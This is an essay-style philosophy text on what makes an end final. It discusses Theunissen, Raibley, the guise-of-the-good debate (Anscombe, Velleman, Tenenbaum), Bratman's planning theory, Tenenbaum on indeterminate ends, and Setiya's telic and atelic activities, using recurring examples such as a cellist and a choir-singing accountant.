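In the third step, Theunissen explains why the concept has to be so rich. If hearing a tapped rhythm were enough for a final end, someone could have hundreds of final ends without having a better life. She quotes Raz's remark that it may be good for him to have an ice cream now without its making his life any better. She therefore argues that each of her conditions is a necessary part of a good life. She says that pursuing things one believes worthless would be incoherent, and that incoherence does more harm in an end that structures a life than elsewhere.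 In her view, a life doesn't go well if it has no plan or structure, or if the person drops every end before becoming properly engaged with it. Together, the four conditions are supposed to cover everything the person contributes to a good life, and the rest depends on luck.

In the 2023 chapter, Theunissen connects this with Aristotle's idea that living things do well by using their characteristic powers in the right way. Valuing uses our powers of thought, action and feeling, which correspond roughly to the kinds of condition on her list. She also says there that people have final ends that "give meaning and point to what we do". For example, having the study of philosophy as a final end shapes a decision to go to a conference on a Sunday morning rather than stay in bed.

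Theunissen thinks final ends must also give reasons to other people, because we ought to protect everyone's capacity to have such ends and to help with some of them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that someone's aim of climbing Kilimanjaro gives a reason only to the climber. Theunissen replies that anyone can see what is good about the climb, which takes skill, long training, knowledge of the mountain, and self-reliance or trust in other people. It would be much harder to see what is good about a passing urge to tap on a worktop.

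All of this makes the rich concept useful to Theunissen, but it doesn't show that an end has to meet all four conditions to be final. She challenges anyone who finds long-range guidance too strong a requirement to offer a weaker basis that would still explain human value. That is a reasonable challenge to a rival theory of human value, but whether the retired teacher does the crossword for its own sake surely doesn't depend on what makes people valuable.

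Theunissen already separates the two subjects in one respect. She thinks someone who pursues ethically bad ends won't have a good life, but she doesn't deny that a bad end can be final. She says people are valuable because they can pursue final ends that are valuable and suit them. She could treat long-range guidance in the same way. A final end would then be anything a person pursues for its own sake, and people would be valuable because they can have final ends that last, organise a life and matter to them. This would explain human value just as well, and the teacher's crossword would count as a final end.

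The rich concept also affects who counts, because the more a final end requires, the more people lack the capacity for one. In *The Value of Humanity, by L. Nandi Theunissen* (2020), Kraut quotes Theunissen's statement in the book that her account doesn't extend to people in an irreversible coma or with profound disabilities. A man with advanced dementia may love singing with his visitors and be sad when they stop, although he can't plan as far as the next day. Singing is one of his final ends on the simple view but not on the demanding view, which also implies that he has lost the capacity for final ends if he can't recover. In her dissertation, Theunissen calls cases of profound disability difficult and says that her account gives no guidance about them.

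Kraut objects that we don't need to know whether a creature can lead a good life before helping it. If an animal is suffering horribly under a fallen tree, its suffering is reason enough to lift the tree. Theunissen later wrote that she is prepared to accept that what is good for any living being gives us reasons. This seems right about both the animal and the man who sings, but it means that the capacity for final ends explains less.

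It is also unclear whether a richer concept makes those reasons any stronger. Walden, in *Review of Theunissen, L. Nandi. The Value of Humanity*, compares the argument with one about motor oil. Oil is valuable because it lubricates engines, so we have a reason not to spoil it, but we might have a better reason to paint a fence with it. We want our reasons not to destroy people to be much harder to outweigh. Walden says that Theunissen follows Raz in thinking it wrong to destroy valuable things for amusement, even a chair. Walden replies that smashing a good chair may be merely wasteful. Adding conditions to the concept of a final end does not answer this objection.

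### Stable values

Some theories of well-being use a similar concept with different conditions. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) proposes that a person's life goes well to the extent that she realises her values through her own activity. To value something in this sense, she must have a stable attitude in favour of it for its own sake, such as enjoying, loving or esteeming it. She must also identify with that attitude, seeing it as representing who she is and who she wants to be. The attitude must shape her emotions and practical thinking, and she must be disposed to see it as justifying what she does.

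Raibley's theory relies largely on identification where Theunissen's relies on the belief in value. Raibley says people who value something typically also believe it is good in some sense, but they needn't believe it is *objectively* good. Rafael could therefore value football by coming to think of himself as a fan, whatever he says about its worth. The man with the radios could also value having them on, if he liked it and was happy to be that sort of person. The retired teacher probably counts as valuing the crossword, since the theory doesn't separately require a value to guide long-range plans. The audition doesn't count, however much the cellist worries about it, because the attitude has to be noninstrumental.

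Raibley needs such a concept because rival theories count too many things as contributing to a good life. If satisfying any desire benefits us, then we benefit from acting on an urge to knock down icicles or a compulsion to wash our hands. We also benefit when a stranger we once met on a train recovers from an illness, if we wanted him to, even if we never hear about it. The values-based theory avoids these results by requiring that we value the thing and play an active part in bringing it about.

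The theory's most surprising condition, that a person doesn't really value a thing if she is ignorant of its true nature, makes sense because the theory is about well-being. A woman might give twenty years to running a charity without knowing that its founder steals the donations. We could reasonably say that those years went less well for her than she thought. But running the charity was one of her ends all along, and she pursued it for its own sake, so an account of ends should not include this condition.

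Raibley also came to think values play only a limited part in well-being. If identifying with an attitude requires reflection, the theory may leave out ordinary desires and unconscious processes that also affect how well a life goes. In the revised version, a person's values should cohere with her drives and hard-wired emotional responses. So even on a theory built around values, something people do without reflection, like tapping a rhythm while the kettle boils, can make a small difference to how well their lives go.

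### Necessary conditions, typical marks or degrees

Theunissen's "if and only if" makes each condition necessary, so failing one has the same result as failing all four. Scheffler more cautiously describes what valuing *normally* involves. He calls it a syndrome, which in medicine is a group of symptoms that usually occur together, though a patient can lack one and still have the illness.

Cases that fail just one condition seem to support Scheffler's caution. If someone asks whether learning Italian is a final end for the man whose books are still in their wrapping, the natural answer is "sort of". The same goes for the teacher's crossword and the library that the trustee would not mourn. Nobody would hesitate over hearing the tapped rhythm, which fails nearly every condition, or playing the cello, which meets them all. We would expect this pattern if the conditions were typical marks of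 an important end. If they were necessary, we would rule out the crossword as confidently as the tapping. Theunissen could reply that she is defining a technical term for a theory, and that our hesitation concerns the ordinary one.

The conditions also come in degrees. Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks many projects would matter less to us if we knew this. Cancer research is one of them, because a cure may be a long way off and would have little time to help anyone. He means that our reasons to carry on would seem weaker, that we would feel less excited by success and less disappointed by failure, and that we might think the work less worthwhile. Any of these attitudes could fade slightly or disappear altogether.

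They needn't fade at the same rate. One researcher might still think the work worthwhile but no longer look forward to going to the lab, while another might stay eager but doubt that the work has a point. It seems arbitrary to pick a moment when curing cancer stopped being a final end for either of them. Theunissen herself, in the 2023 chapter, describes some ends as "more architectonic" than others, meaning they do more to unify a life, and calls the study of philosophy a "more final end". If finality comes in degrees, the cellist's playing can simply be more final than the teacher's crossword.

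An end that guides a person's plans a little less may make up for it by engaging or moving her more, but nothing makes up for it if she doesn't pursue the end for its own sake. If the cellist wants only the salary, no amount of planning, effort or emotion will make the audition a final end.

Degrees of finality could be awkward for Theunissen's larger project. If people's value comes from their capacity for final ends, and some people are capable of ends that are more final than other people's, then some people might seem to be more valuable. According to Kraut, Theunissen agrees with Kant that it makes no sense to ask how much value a person has. Kraut finds this odd, because goodness usually comes in degrees and some people may have a greater natural capacity than others for a good life. Theunissen could reply that only having the capacity matters, however well a person can exercise it,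 just as anyone who can swim is a swimmer, however far they can swim. She could then accept that final ends come in degrees while denying that human value does, but she would have to say how much of the capacity is enough.

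## The view that a final end must be seen as good

Scheffler and Theunissen treat the belief that an end is worthwhile as one condition among several. Philosophers in the rationalist tradition consider it the most important, because they think nothing is an agent's final end unless the agent sees something good in it. They don't require the end to last, organise a life or stir the emotions.

This view rests on a thesis usually called the guise of the good. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, states it as the claim that whenever we act intentionally, we take what we are doing to be good. "Good" has a broad sense here, so if the cellist simply thinks that playing is fun, that counts as taking it to be good. Versions of the thesis go back at least to Plato, and Kant called one of them an "old formula of the schools". Hobbes reversed it, holding that people call things good because they desire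 them.

The thesis matters most for final ends. The cellist needn't see anything good in scales except that they might help her win the audition. But if she plays the cello for its own sake, the appeal of playing can't come from a further end, so she has to see something good in playing itself.

### The saucer of mud and the radios

Anscombe imagined someone who says that he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything and that he just wants it. We would probably try to find out what he sees in it. He might say that the mud is a symbol of something, that he likes the feel of it, or that he wants something to call his own, and any of these answers would help us understand him. But if he rejects them all and insists that he just wants it, we no longer understand him.

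Anscombe's other example is a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. She accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer to "Why?" in some cases, but thought it would be unintelligible if he gave it. The difference may be effort, since carrying books up a ladder all afternoon takes much more of it than tapping on a worktop.

Anscombe concluded that a person "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good" (quoted in Bond, *On Desiring the Desirable*). She added that what he sees in it must really be one of the many forms of good. A man who wants some mud can therefore be wrong about the mud but not about what counts as a good. His desire makes sense if he expects the mud to feel cool and silky, even if it turns out to be full of grit. But if all he can say for it is that it is brown, he hasn't told us what is good about it.

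Quinn imagines a man who turns on every radio he sees, but not to hear music or news or to get anything else from having it on. Quinn uses the example to argue that a disposition to do something can't by itself make doing it reasonable. We can predict from the man's disposition that he will turn on a radio, but we still can't see any point in his doing so. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, stresses that the man can't see any point in it either. Acting on such an urge would feel mechanical and alien to him, whereas acting on an ordinary desire makes sense to the person doing it.

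The mud example shows that we can't make sense of a person wanting just any object for its own sake, and the radio example shows that adding a strong and reliable urge doesn't help. On the simple view, having the radios on is still one of the man's final ends. A rationalist would say that he never had any reasons for having them on, so the radios can't be where his reasons stop.

But the man may also replace flat batteries and look for sockets, as people do when they have an end. A critic can say that he has a final end, though a very strange one. The two cases are good evidence that an end makes sense to an agent only if the agent sees something good in it, but weaker evidence that an agent who sees nothing good in it has no end at all.

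### How reason takes part in choosing optional ends

The cellist can see something good in beekeeping and in learning Greek, but neither is one of her ends. Reath's *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason* gives a Kantian account of what is needed, beyond seeing good in something, for it to be a person's end. The account covers final ends that matter to a person but that neither morality nor reason requires, such as learning to bake bread, travelling down the Amazon or having children.

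Non-moral final ends are awkward for Kantians. Most Kantians agree that reason doesn't prescribe any of these ends, and that we choose them because they interest us. Reason's only role might then be to find means and check that our ends are consistent, which is roughly the Humean view. Rational intuitionists think that reason discovers which ends are worth pursuing, and that their worth doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Reath looks for a position between the two, on which reason provides a procedure for assessing ends and then a way of committing ourselves to them.

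The procedure comes from the philosopher Thomas Hill. A person who deliberates properly tries to justify an end *to herself*. If the cellist is thinking of spending a year learning all six Bach suites, she should ask whether she will be satisfied, now and later, with what this commitment makes of her. She should also give some weight to other people's judgement, for instance by asking whether a friend who would hate to do it can see why it is worth doing.

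Reath's boldest claim is that something is a good reason for an end because it would survive this kind of reflection, so the procedure does more than help us find good reasons. Hill says the same even about severe pain, which he thinks is a reason for choice because reflective people always count it as one.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because whether the cellist ought to be satisfied with herself seems to depend on whether learning the suites is worthwhile, which is what she wanted to find out. Reath answers that deliberation has two stages. First, something about the suites attracts her and strikes her as a reason to learn them. She then reflects on this impression, confirms or corrects it, and settles how much weight it has. That explains how she could correct herself without consulting a list of independent values. Still, if we asked why she was satisfied with her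 choice, she would talk about the music, not the procedure. Reath also allows that a criminal might pass the test by taking satisfaction in his own cunning and courage, so the test does more to exclude pointless ends than wicked ones.

Once she has judged the suites worth learning, the cellist still has to commit herself to learning them. Reath compares this with promising. Someone who has promised to write a paper has a reason to write it that doesn't depend on how interesting the topic is, so finding the topic dull doesn't release them. If the cellist has made learning the suites her end, being bored one day isn't a good enough reason to skip practice. If the boredom lasts, it may be a good reason to give up the end, and her commitment then lapses. Ends that matter more to her can outweigh learning the suites at any time.

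One might object that if deciding to do something were enough to give us a reason to do it, we could justify any foolish plan by adopting it. Reath replies that a commitment adds nothing to the merits of an end. It works more like a demand for consistency, which the cellist can meet either by practising or by dropping the plan. This seems right, and it explains why never opening the score is a mistake for her but not for someone who only admires the suites.

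Reath doesn't think people choose all their ends this deliberately. Often they drift into an activity, find that it has become important to them, and only then endorse it, which he also counts as setting an end. But playing was presumably one of the cellist's ends before she reflected on it. His account therefore explains how reason can take part in having a final end better than it explains what having one is.

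### Can choosing an end make it good?

Korsgaard gives choice a larger role. In passages that Reath quotes, she says that rational choice "makes its object good" and so has a "value-conferring status". On the strong version of this claim, which she finds in Kant, a person's rational choice of an end gives every rational being a reason to bring it about. On a weaker version, choosing the end changes its standing only for the chooser. Either version fits her distinction between final and intrinsic goods.

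The philosopher Donald Regan objects that a rational choice must respond to something. If the cellist chose the cello because of what is good about playing it, then playing it was good before she chose it. If nothing about it was good beforehand, her choice was arbitrary. Reath accepts this and revises Korsgaard's claim. He holds that value depends on human interests and responses in general, but that a single act of choice doesn't make anything good. It only gives the chooser the additional reason that comes from commitment.

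In a related criticism, critics say that Korsgaard's image of a reflective agent "backing up" from her desires to decide whether to act on them puts those desires outside reason, where they can have no bearing on what she should do. Pendlebury, in *The Kantian's Desire*, replies that even if desires come from outside reason, reason can give them their weight in deliberation. On that view, the cellist's love of playing needn't start as a judgement to count when she decides how to spend the year.

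### Seeing the good of an end and finding the means to it

If the rationalists are right so far, someone who saw nothing good in a final end would be hard to understand. In *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, O'Connell (2024) argues that such a person also could not work out how to achieve that end.

He argues against what he calls the Theoretical Conception, on which it is simply a fact that one action is a means to another, whatever the agent thinks of the end. Decision theory fits this picture well. We can work out the probabilities in the expected utility formula without looking at the utilities, and the agent doesn't have to think any of the outcomes is good. In an earlier dissertation, *The Efficacy of the Good*, O'Connell (2018) finds a similar view in Kant, for whom claims about means rest on causal regularities. So a rationalist about ends can hold the Theoretical Conception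 about means.

The argument of *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* has roughly these steps:

1. Agents can identify the means to their ends.
2. What counts as a means depends on the agent's reasons for acting.
3. Those reasons reveal what the agent takes to be good about the end.
4. So agents can successfully identify means to their final ends only if they see those ends as intrinsically good.

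Suppose a cellist wants there to be music at her mother's birthday party. Whether playing a recording will do depends on what she sees as good about having music there. It will do if she cares about her mother hearing a sarabande, but not if she sees the good in giving her mother something she has made herself. When an end is instrumental, the further end it serves can settle which means are suitable. For example, someone who wants to open her car so that she can drive to the shop won't use a method that wrecks the car. A final end serves no further end, so something else has to settle this.

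A decision theorist can reply that we need only describe the outcomes in more detail. If we give a utility of 6 to the cellist playing at the party herself and 1 to a recording, then by the formula she should play. O'Connell might ask how the cellist knows which details to score, since she presumably wouldn't score the colour of the music stand. But the decision theorist can say that she prefers some outcomes to others and is indifferent between the rest. The same is true even of the man with the radios, who may be content with a radio that only hisses but not with one that is unplugged. The cellist example shows that finding means requires a fairly detailed idea of the end, but not that it must be an idea of something good.

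O'Connell also argues, in an abstract on the PhilPeople page *Rory O'Connell*, that we can't coherently conceive of an agent who reasons only about means. If so, decision theory leaves something out even when it correctly predicts what people will do.

### Despair, spite and doing something because it is bad

Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, reports the objection critics make to the guise of the good, that people sometimes act from malice, hatred, despair and apathy. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that we often want things we regard as worthless or bad, and want them under just those descriptions. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, agrees, and complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square".

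Velleman imagines being so bitterly disappointed that all attempts to improve things seem absurd. He stays at home, keeps the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He isn't trying to feel better, since that would seem as ludicrous as any other project. If smashing plates struck him as good, even just for someone in despair, he would avoid it. He smashes them because doing so seems utterly worthless, and in his mood a worthless act makes sense.

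Gary Watson gives an example closer to spite, in which a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player needn't think this would be good in any way.

Velleman's most extreme case is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe thought we could make sense of this if Satan saw goodness as slavish and valued the freedom of refusing to submit to it. Velleman replies that such a Satan is still pursuing liberty and glory, which makes him "a rather sappy Satan". In Velleman's view, the real Satan wants evil while knowing that it is evil.

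Velleman explains how someone can desire something as bad by contrasting desire with belief. Nobody can believe that they are five inches taller than they really are, though anyone can imagine it, because belief aims at the truth and imagination doesn't. Velleman thinks desire aims only at what is *attainable*, so we can wish for things that seem impossible but can't desire them. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, nobody could desire something as bad. Someone who desires a thing regards it as something to bring about, without trying to get right whether it should be brought about. A desire therefore doesn't justify an action, just as a fantasy doesn't justify a belief.

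Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue in Lauria and Deonna's volume that we need not value what we want. The editors group their chapter with motivational views of desire, which focus on how desires move us to act. Döring and Eker's conclusion doesn't depend on anyone being perverse. A man might want another go on a fairground ride while being undecided, or having no opinion, about whether it would be good. As with Rafael and football, our only evidence that he judged it good would be that he wants it.

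### How rationalists reply

Tenenbaum notes that Satan doesn't seem to be attracted by foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring activities, though these are bad too. If badness as such attracted him, we would expect him to want all of them at least a little. He seems to be drawn only to moral evil, and perhaps he sees something in it that he doesn't see in bad music. This is a fair point about Satan, but a taste can be selective without depending on a judgement, since someone can like the sourness of lemons without liking sour milk.

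In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz distinguishes two easily confused claims. One is that people can do something for the reason that they believe it is bad. The other is that the features that make an action bad can motivate someone who has no false beliefs about it. The second seems easier for a rationalist to accept. For example, cruelty may make a joke both wrong and funny, and someone may tell it to get the laugh. Raz defends the guise of the good and thinks he can explain why such cases appear to conflict with it.

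In another standard example, a jealous lover smashes a photograph of his beloved. He may see nothing good in a broken photograph, but Tenenbaum suggests that he could see something good in *breaking* it. We could say the same about Velleman's example of smashing crockery, except that Velleman insists he would stop if smashing it seemed good.

The philosopher Alex Gregory suggests stating the rationalist's idea as the guise of reasons instead of the guise of the good. The guise of reasons holds that we desire to act only in ways that we believe we have reason to act. Velleman seems to accept something close to this, because the man in despair does what makes sense to him. The man with the radios can't say that what he does makes sense to him. A rationalist could therefore concede that a final end need not seem good, and still require the agent to see some reason to pursue it.

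Kieran Setiya thinks such requirements are unnecessary. He argues that a person who acts intentionally must know the reason that *explains* her action, but she can know it while thinking it a bad reason. Tenenbaum replies that this confuses how we explain other people's actions with how we decide what to do ourselves. We can see that someone else believes something on poor evidence, but it is much harder to believe something ourselves on evidence we consider inadequate. The reply depends on action being like belief in this respect, which Velleman denies.

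### Ends that only appear good

Many rationalists now defend a weaker claim, that what we want need only *appear* good to us. Tenenbaum compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even after we have measured them. Similarly, hitting his opponent could appear good to a squash player who knows that it wouldn't be. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tenenbaum's book *Appearances of the Good* holds that to desire something is for it to appear good to you.

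Hawkins gives a more disturbing example, taken from Watson. An exhausted mother, bathing a baby who won't stop crying, has a sudden desire to drown it. To save the belief version of the thesis, we could say that she really wants relief and believes relief would be good. Hawkins thinks this misdescribes the temptation, because for a moment drowning the baby is what attracts her. If her desire is only an appearance that drowning the baby would be good, we don't have to say she believes it would be.

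The weaker claim excludes nothing if "appears good" means only "attracts". Velleman notes that someone can find his dinner indigestible just by having a cramp, without forming any view of the dinner. If finding something good is like that, having the radios on appears good to Quinn's man simply because he is drawn to turn them on. A defender therefore has to say that appearing good involves more than attracting. Hawkins says the difference is in how an object of desire enters our awareness, which makes pursuing it feel intelligible. That is plausible, but it relies on a difference in experience that is hard to describe independently.

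Even with that addition, the weaker claim counts many things as final ends. The rhythm that the cellist taps appears good to her, and the drug presumably appears good to the unwilling addict, so both would be final ends if the agent only had to pursue them for their own sake and find them attractive in this way. The rationalist's condition may explain why an end makes sense to someone, but not why it is important in her life.

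### Animals and small children

A toddler wants to stack bricks long before she has the concept of being worth wanting. Velleman thinks we have to teach children this concept, and that we do so by disciplining desires they already have. If a final end required a *belief* that something is good, the toddler would have no final ends, and neither would a dog that loves chasing sticks.

Saying that the bricks only appear good may not be enough. Hawkins observes that philosophers usually think a person needs the same concepts to see a chocolate bar in a lunchbox as to believe that it is there. If so, something could appear good only to a creature with the concept of goodness. She suggests that children who can't yet speak have "proto-concepts", simpler ways of representing things that are enough for desire. Newborns don't qualify, because they can't focus on objects, though she allows that they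 have drives and reflexes.

Hawkins's older child is Frances, a young badger in a children's book, who takes bites of her sandwich, pickle and chocolate bar in turn so that she finishes them all at the same time. Frances has no belief about the worth of this ritual and couldn't give a reason for it, but it appeals to her. Hawkins thinks it natural to say that Frances sees something good in it. The toddler could see something good in her bricks in the same way.

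Tenenbaum describes a different approach, inspired by Aristotle, on which a cat hunts mice because that is what cats do by nature, and hunting is good for the cat whether or not the cat represents it as good. Humans also pursue what is good for them, but they do so through an idea of what is good. Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin describe our capacity to act as a capacity to pursue what we *take* to be good. This approach lets animals have ends of a kind without evaluative beliefs. But it makes having an end different for a cat than for an adult human, and a toddler with her bricks doesn't fit either description well.

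## How long and how widely an end must guide action

A toddler who sees something good in stacking bricks may have forgotten about them by lunchtime. If stacking them was one of her final ends, a final end can last as little as twenty minutes. Whims raised this problem for the simple view. We could exclude them by requiring a final end to last or to affect much of what a person does, but these two requirements can give different results.

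Four people make music for its own sake. A man hums while he washes up and stops when he finishes. For a month, a student plays her new ukulele between lectures, neglects her friends and plans a summer of busking, and then she forgets about it. An accountant has sung in a choir every Thursday for twenty years and loves it, but he never thinks about singing on other days. A cellist's love of playing has affected where she lives, how she spends her mornings and whom she knows.

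The humming is brief and narrow, the craze is brief but wide, the choir is lasting but narrow, and the cello is both lasting and wide. The main positions classify them roughly like this:

| A final end is one that the agent... | Humming | Ukulele craze | Weekly choir | Cello |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pursues for its own sake | Final | Final | Final | Final |
| intrinsically desires | Final, if hearing the tune is a reward in itself | Final, on the same condition | Final | Final |
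| cares about for its own sake | Not final | Final, if she would have resisted losing it | Final, if he would resist losing it | Final |
| values and lets guide a life | Not final | Not final | Unclear | Final |
| sees as good in itself | Final, if he sees something good in it | Final, on the same condition | Final | Final |

In the third week of her craze, the student would have been horrified by a pill that removed her interest in the ukulele, so by Frankfurt's test she cared about playing it. His test can therefore exclude whims without requiring an end to last. Theunissen's demand for stability excludes the craze. Her account doesn't settle the case of the choir, just as it didn't settle the cellist's wish for her section's bows to move together.

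### The case for keeping finality and reach apart

The reasons for an action often end with something small. Weinberg (2021), in *Ultimate Meaning*, quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that chains of justification "come repeatedly to an end within life". Nagel thinks that, even without a larger purpose, it is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, see an exhibition by a painter one admires, or stop a child from touching a hot stove.

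The stove is a poor example of a local end. Pulling the child's hand away takes a second, but most people who do it cared about children's safety yesterday and will care about it tomorrow. Attributing the man's humming to a lasting end of enjoying himself would not help us distinguish it from the cello, because almost everyone has that end, and every whim would then count as part of a lifelong project.

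A stronger argument comes from cases where an end starts to guide more of a person's actions. Suppose the accountant's interest in singing grows when he turns sixty. He takes lessons, goes to festivals abroad, and moves to a town with a better choir. Singing now guides much more of what he does, but he wants to sing for the same reason as before. If an end had to guide this much action to be final, singing would have become a final end only when he turned sixty. It is hard to say what it was before then, since he wasn't singing as a means to anything.

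Someone might add that how widely an end guides action depends partly on luck. A woman with three jobs may love music as much as the cellist does but have no chance to organise anything around it, and it would be odd if a rise in her rent could stop music from being a final end for her. A defender of the guidance requirement can reply that the end need only be *disposed* to guide her, meaning that it would shape her plans if she had more time. This reply doesn't help with the accountant, who had plenty of time at fifty but no such disposition.

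### How plans and policies guide action

The opposing case starts from what it takes to pursue anything over time. Bratman (2017) holds in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that human beings are planning agents, and that almost everything we do intentionally is part of a longer activity we have partly planned.

Suppose the cellist decides in January to perform all six Bach suites in December. Her plan settles whether to spend the year on Bach, so she doesn't ask herself again every morning. It also requires her to find the means, such as a hall and a way to play the sixth suite, which Bach wrote for a five-string instrument. And it filters out options that conflict with it, so she turns down a December tour without weighing it against the concert.

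According to Millgram's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's book of the same name, Bratman's original reason for not reconsidering a plan whenever something attractive comes along was that people have limited minds and can't constantly rethink everything. In Millgram's example, Timna plans to spend two hours studying for an exam, so she needn't think about films, the gym or a shift at the restaurant where she used to work. Once she has adopted the plan, she needs a special reason to give it up.

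People also have general policies, including policies about how much weight to give something when they deliberate. Bratman uses policies of this kind to explain valuing, which on his account is roughly having a policy of treating something as a reason. The cellist has a policy of giving weight to music when she chooses where to live. She has no such policy about beekeeping, although she can see that it is worthwhile. The accountant's policy covers only Thursdays, when he turns down dinner invitations to go to choir. At fifty he would still have taken a job in a town without a choir. The man at the sink has no policy about humming.

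This is a good account of how an end guides someone, but it doesn't settle whether the end is final. The cellist may have a policy of giving great weight to sleep in the week before an audition, purely because she plays badly when tired. An end can also have weight without a policy. A father who gets up in the night when his daughter cries has probably never adopted a policy of treating her crying as a reason.

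Plans have levels, which makes it harder to say how long an end lasts. Bratman gives the example of someone who switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps the overall plan of earning a law degree. If the student moves on from the ukulele to the accordion and then to the banjo, she may have had three short crazes, or she may have one lasting interest in learning instruments. To decide, we could ask whether the broader interest influenced what she took up. It probably did if she went looking for a new instrument when the ukulele began to bore her, but probably didn't if somebody happened to leave an accordion in her flat and her next craze after the banjo is for sourdough.

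### Ends that no single action completes

Planning is necessary because we can't act at a distance, as Ferrero (2022) puts it in *Introduction to Part 7* of a handbook on agency. In January the cellist can intend to play in December, but she can't do the playing until then. Anything she wants to happen in December has to result from what she does now or what she does later. So she needs to stay motivated for months, during which her outlook may change.

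Ferrero also distinguishes continuous activities from unified ones. Someone who follows a trail of breadcrumbs or adds stones to a pile does one thing after another, while someone building a house has to fit each step into an overall structure. The accountant's first twenty years in the choir resemble adding stones to a pile. He went each Thursday because he had enjoyed the previous one, not because of a plan for the rest. An end can therefore last a long time while guiding very little. The cellist's year of Bach is more like building a house, although it is much shorter than the accountant's twenty years.

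Tenenbaum, in *Precis of rational powers in action*, argues that theories of rationality have paid too much attention to momentary choices between sharply defined outcomes. Many of our ends are long-term and indeterminate, so no single momentary action achieves them, and what would count as success is partly open. For example, someone writing a book hasn't specified everything about it in advance (*Rational Powers in Action I*).

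A person can fail to achieve an indeterminate end like the cellist's through a series of choices that each seem reasonable. Suppose first that she needs exactly 200 mornings of practice this year to learn the suites. She can skip 165 mornings, but skipping one more would ruin the plan and would clearly be a mistake. In fact, no exact number of mornings separates knowing the suites from not knowing them. One more missed morning never makes the difference, and on any given day she may have something better to do. If she reasons like this every day, she will reach December unable to play the suites.

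*Rational Powers in Action III* describes someone who means to bake a cake but is listening to music. There is no last moment at which he must turn the music off, so he can keep listening until it is obviously too late to bake. Tenenbaum concludes that a person can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment within it. Pursuing an end like this gives us permission to leave what we are doing and work toward that end. We don't have to use the permission at any particular moment, but we have to use it often enough.

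This explains what has gone wrong for the man whose Italian grammar books are still in their wrapping. He had a good reason for not studying on any one evening. His failure is in the whole pattern, so we can't detect it by asking how much weight he gave Italian each time. He could have avoided it by studying on enough evenings, whichever they were, so it seems wrong to blame a particular one, though one could object that some evening must have been decisive even if nobody could tell which.

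Long-term, indeterminate ends also provide the best argument that having an end involves being guided by it. If the man never adjusts his behaviour or plans to learn Italian, he can't be said to be pursuing it, because no single act could count as the pursuit. But this argument doesn't exclude whims, because it requires only that an end guide someone for as long as the pursuit takes, whether that is a year for the suites, an afternoon for a cake or a minute for a tune. It also applies to instrumental ends, such as winning an audition for the salary. Long-range guidance therefore seems to be part of having a long-range end, rather than part of having a final one.

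### The doctor outside the hospital

Lukas Gloor's distinction between life goals and life plans depends on how widely an end guides someone. For Gloor, a life goal is an objective that someone pursues for its own sake and with an "optimizing mindset". Someone with this mindset cares about not losing the objective, pursues it in all areas of life rather than only within a role, and looks for better ways of achieving it. People pursue life plans without this mindset.

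Gloor's example is a doctor who cares a great deal about saving lives at the hospital. She doesn't ask which career would let her save the most lives, and she doesn't think of donating money to fight disease in poor countries. Saving lives is part of a life plan for her. It could be a life goal for a colleague who chose medicine after comparing it with other ways of saving lives and who would leave if she found a better one.

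We shouldn't infer that the first doctor treats saving lives as a means, because she may want her patients to live for their own sakes and simply not extend that concern to strangers. Gloor says that life plans usually serve needs such as status or intellectual curiosity, and perhaps they often do, but hers may be an exception. An end can also be narrow for several reasons. If a passenger collapses on her train home and she hurries to help, her concern for life reaches beyond her job, and she may only lack time or imagination for the rest. If she stays in her seat because she is off duty, her end is probably closer to doing her job well. Both doctors could have the same career and save the same number of lives.

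How widely an end influences action is also different from how broad its object is. A mother's love for one child has a very narrow object, but it can affect where she works, how she votes and whether she crosses the road at the lights. Concern for all of humanity has a much broader object but may influence only what a person says in conversation.

The optimizing mindset suits some ends better than others. We might admire a doctor who looks for more efficient ways to save lives, but a man who looks for more efficient ways to be a friend has probably misunderstood friendship. Gloor allows for this with trajectory-based life goals, in which a person tries to live up to a role or ideal, such as being a good parent, rather than to bring about as much as possible of some outcome. Achilles, for example, throws himself into battle without working out whether he will survive long enough to become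 famous, because the bravest warrior wouldn't stop to calculate. Such goals can guide as much of a person's life as any others, even though nobody could measure how much of them has been achieved.

Under Gloor's definition, a life goal must be terminal and must also come with the mindset. This treats finality and reach as separate conditions and reserves the name "life goal" for ends that meet both. We can still say that the accountant sings for the sake of singing.

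### Finishing what we care about

Some ends guide us only until we achieve them. Setiya's *The Midlife Crisis* (2014) draws on a distinction from linguistics between telic activities, which aim at completion, and atelic ones, which don't. An essay of his reprinted by Brewminate lists teaching a class, getting married and earning a raise as telic. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, his examples of atelic activities include reading, walking, parenting and spending time with friends, which nobody can complete.

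Setiya thinks a life built around telic activities undermines itself. If performing the six suites gives the cellist's year its meaning, every good day of practice brings her closer to having nothing left to do. He recommends caring about atelic activities too, and pursuing telic activities partly for the sake of atelic ones. As quoted in *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, he advises us to solve a problem "in order to be at work", and to take up a shared project in order to spend time with friends.

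Whether an activity is atelic does not depend on how long it lasts. Humming at the sink for a minute is atelic, while building a cathedral is telic even though it may take longer than a lifetime. An atelic activity can also be instrumental, as when somebody walks up and down a platform to keep warm.

Weinberg denies that atelic activities contain their own point. When you stack blocks with your children, she argues, the point is your children, the love between you and the joy of playing, which are separate from the stacking even though you get them while you stack. She is right that few parents care about blocks, but stacking them is a way of enjoying your children's company, which makes it a constitutive end. The joy of playing with them isn't a further result that you could get in some other way. Love and intimacy, like walking, also have no point at which they are complete, so if Weinberg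 has found the true end of the activity, we can't use that end up either.

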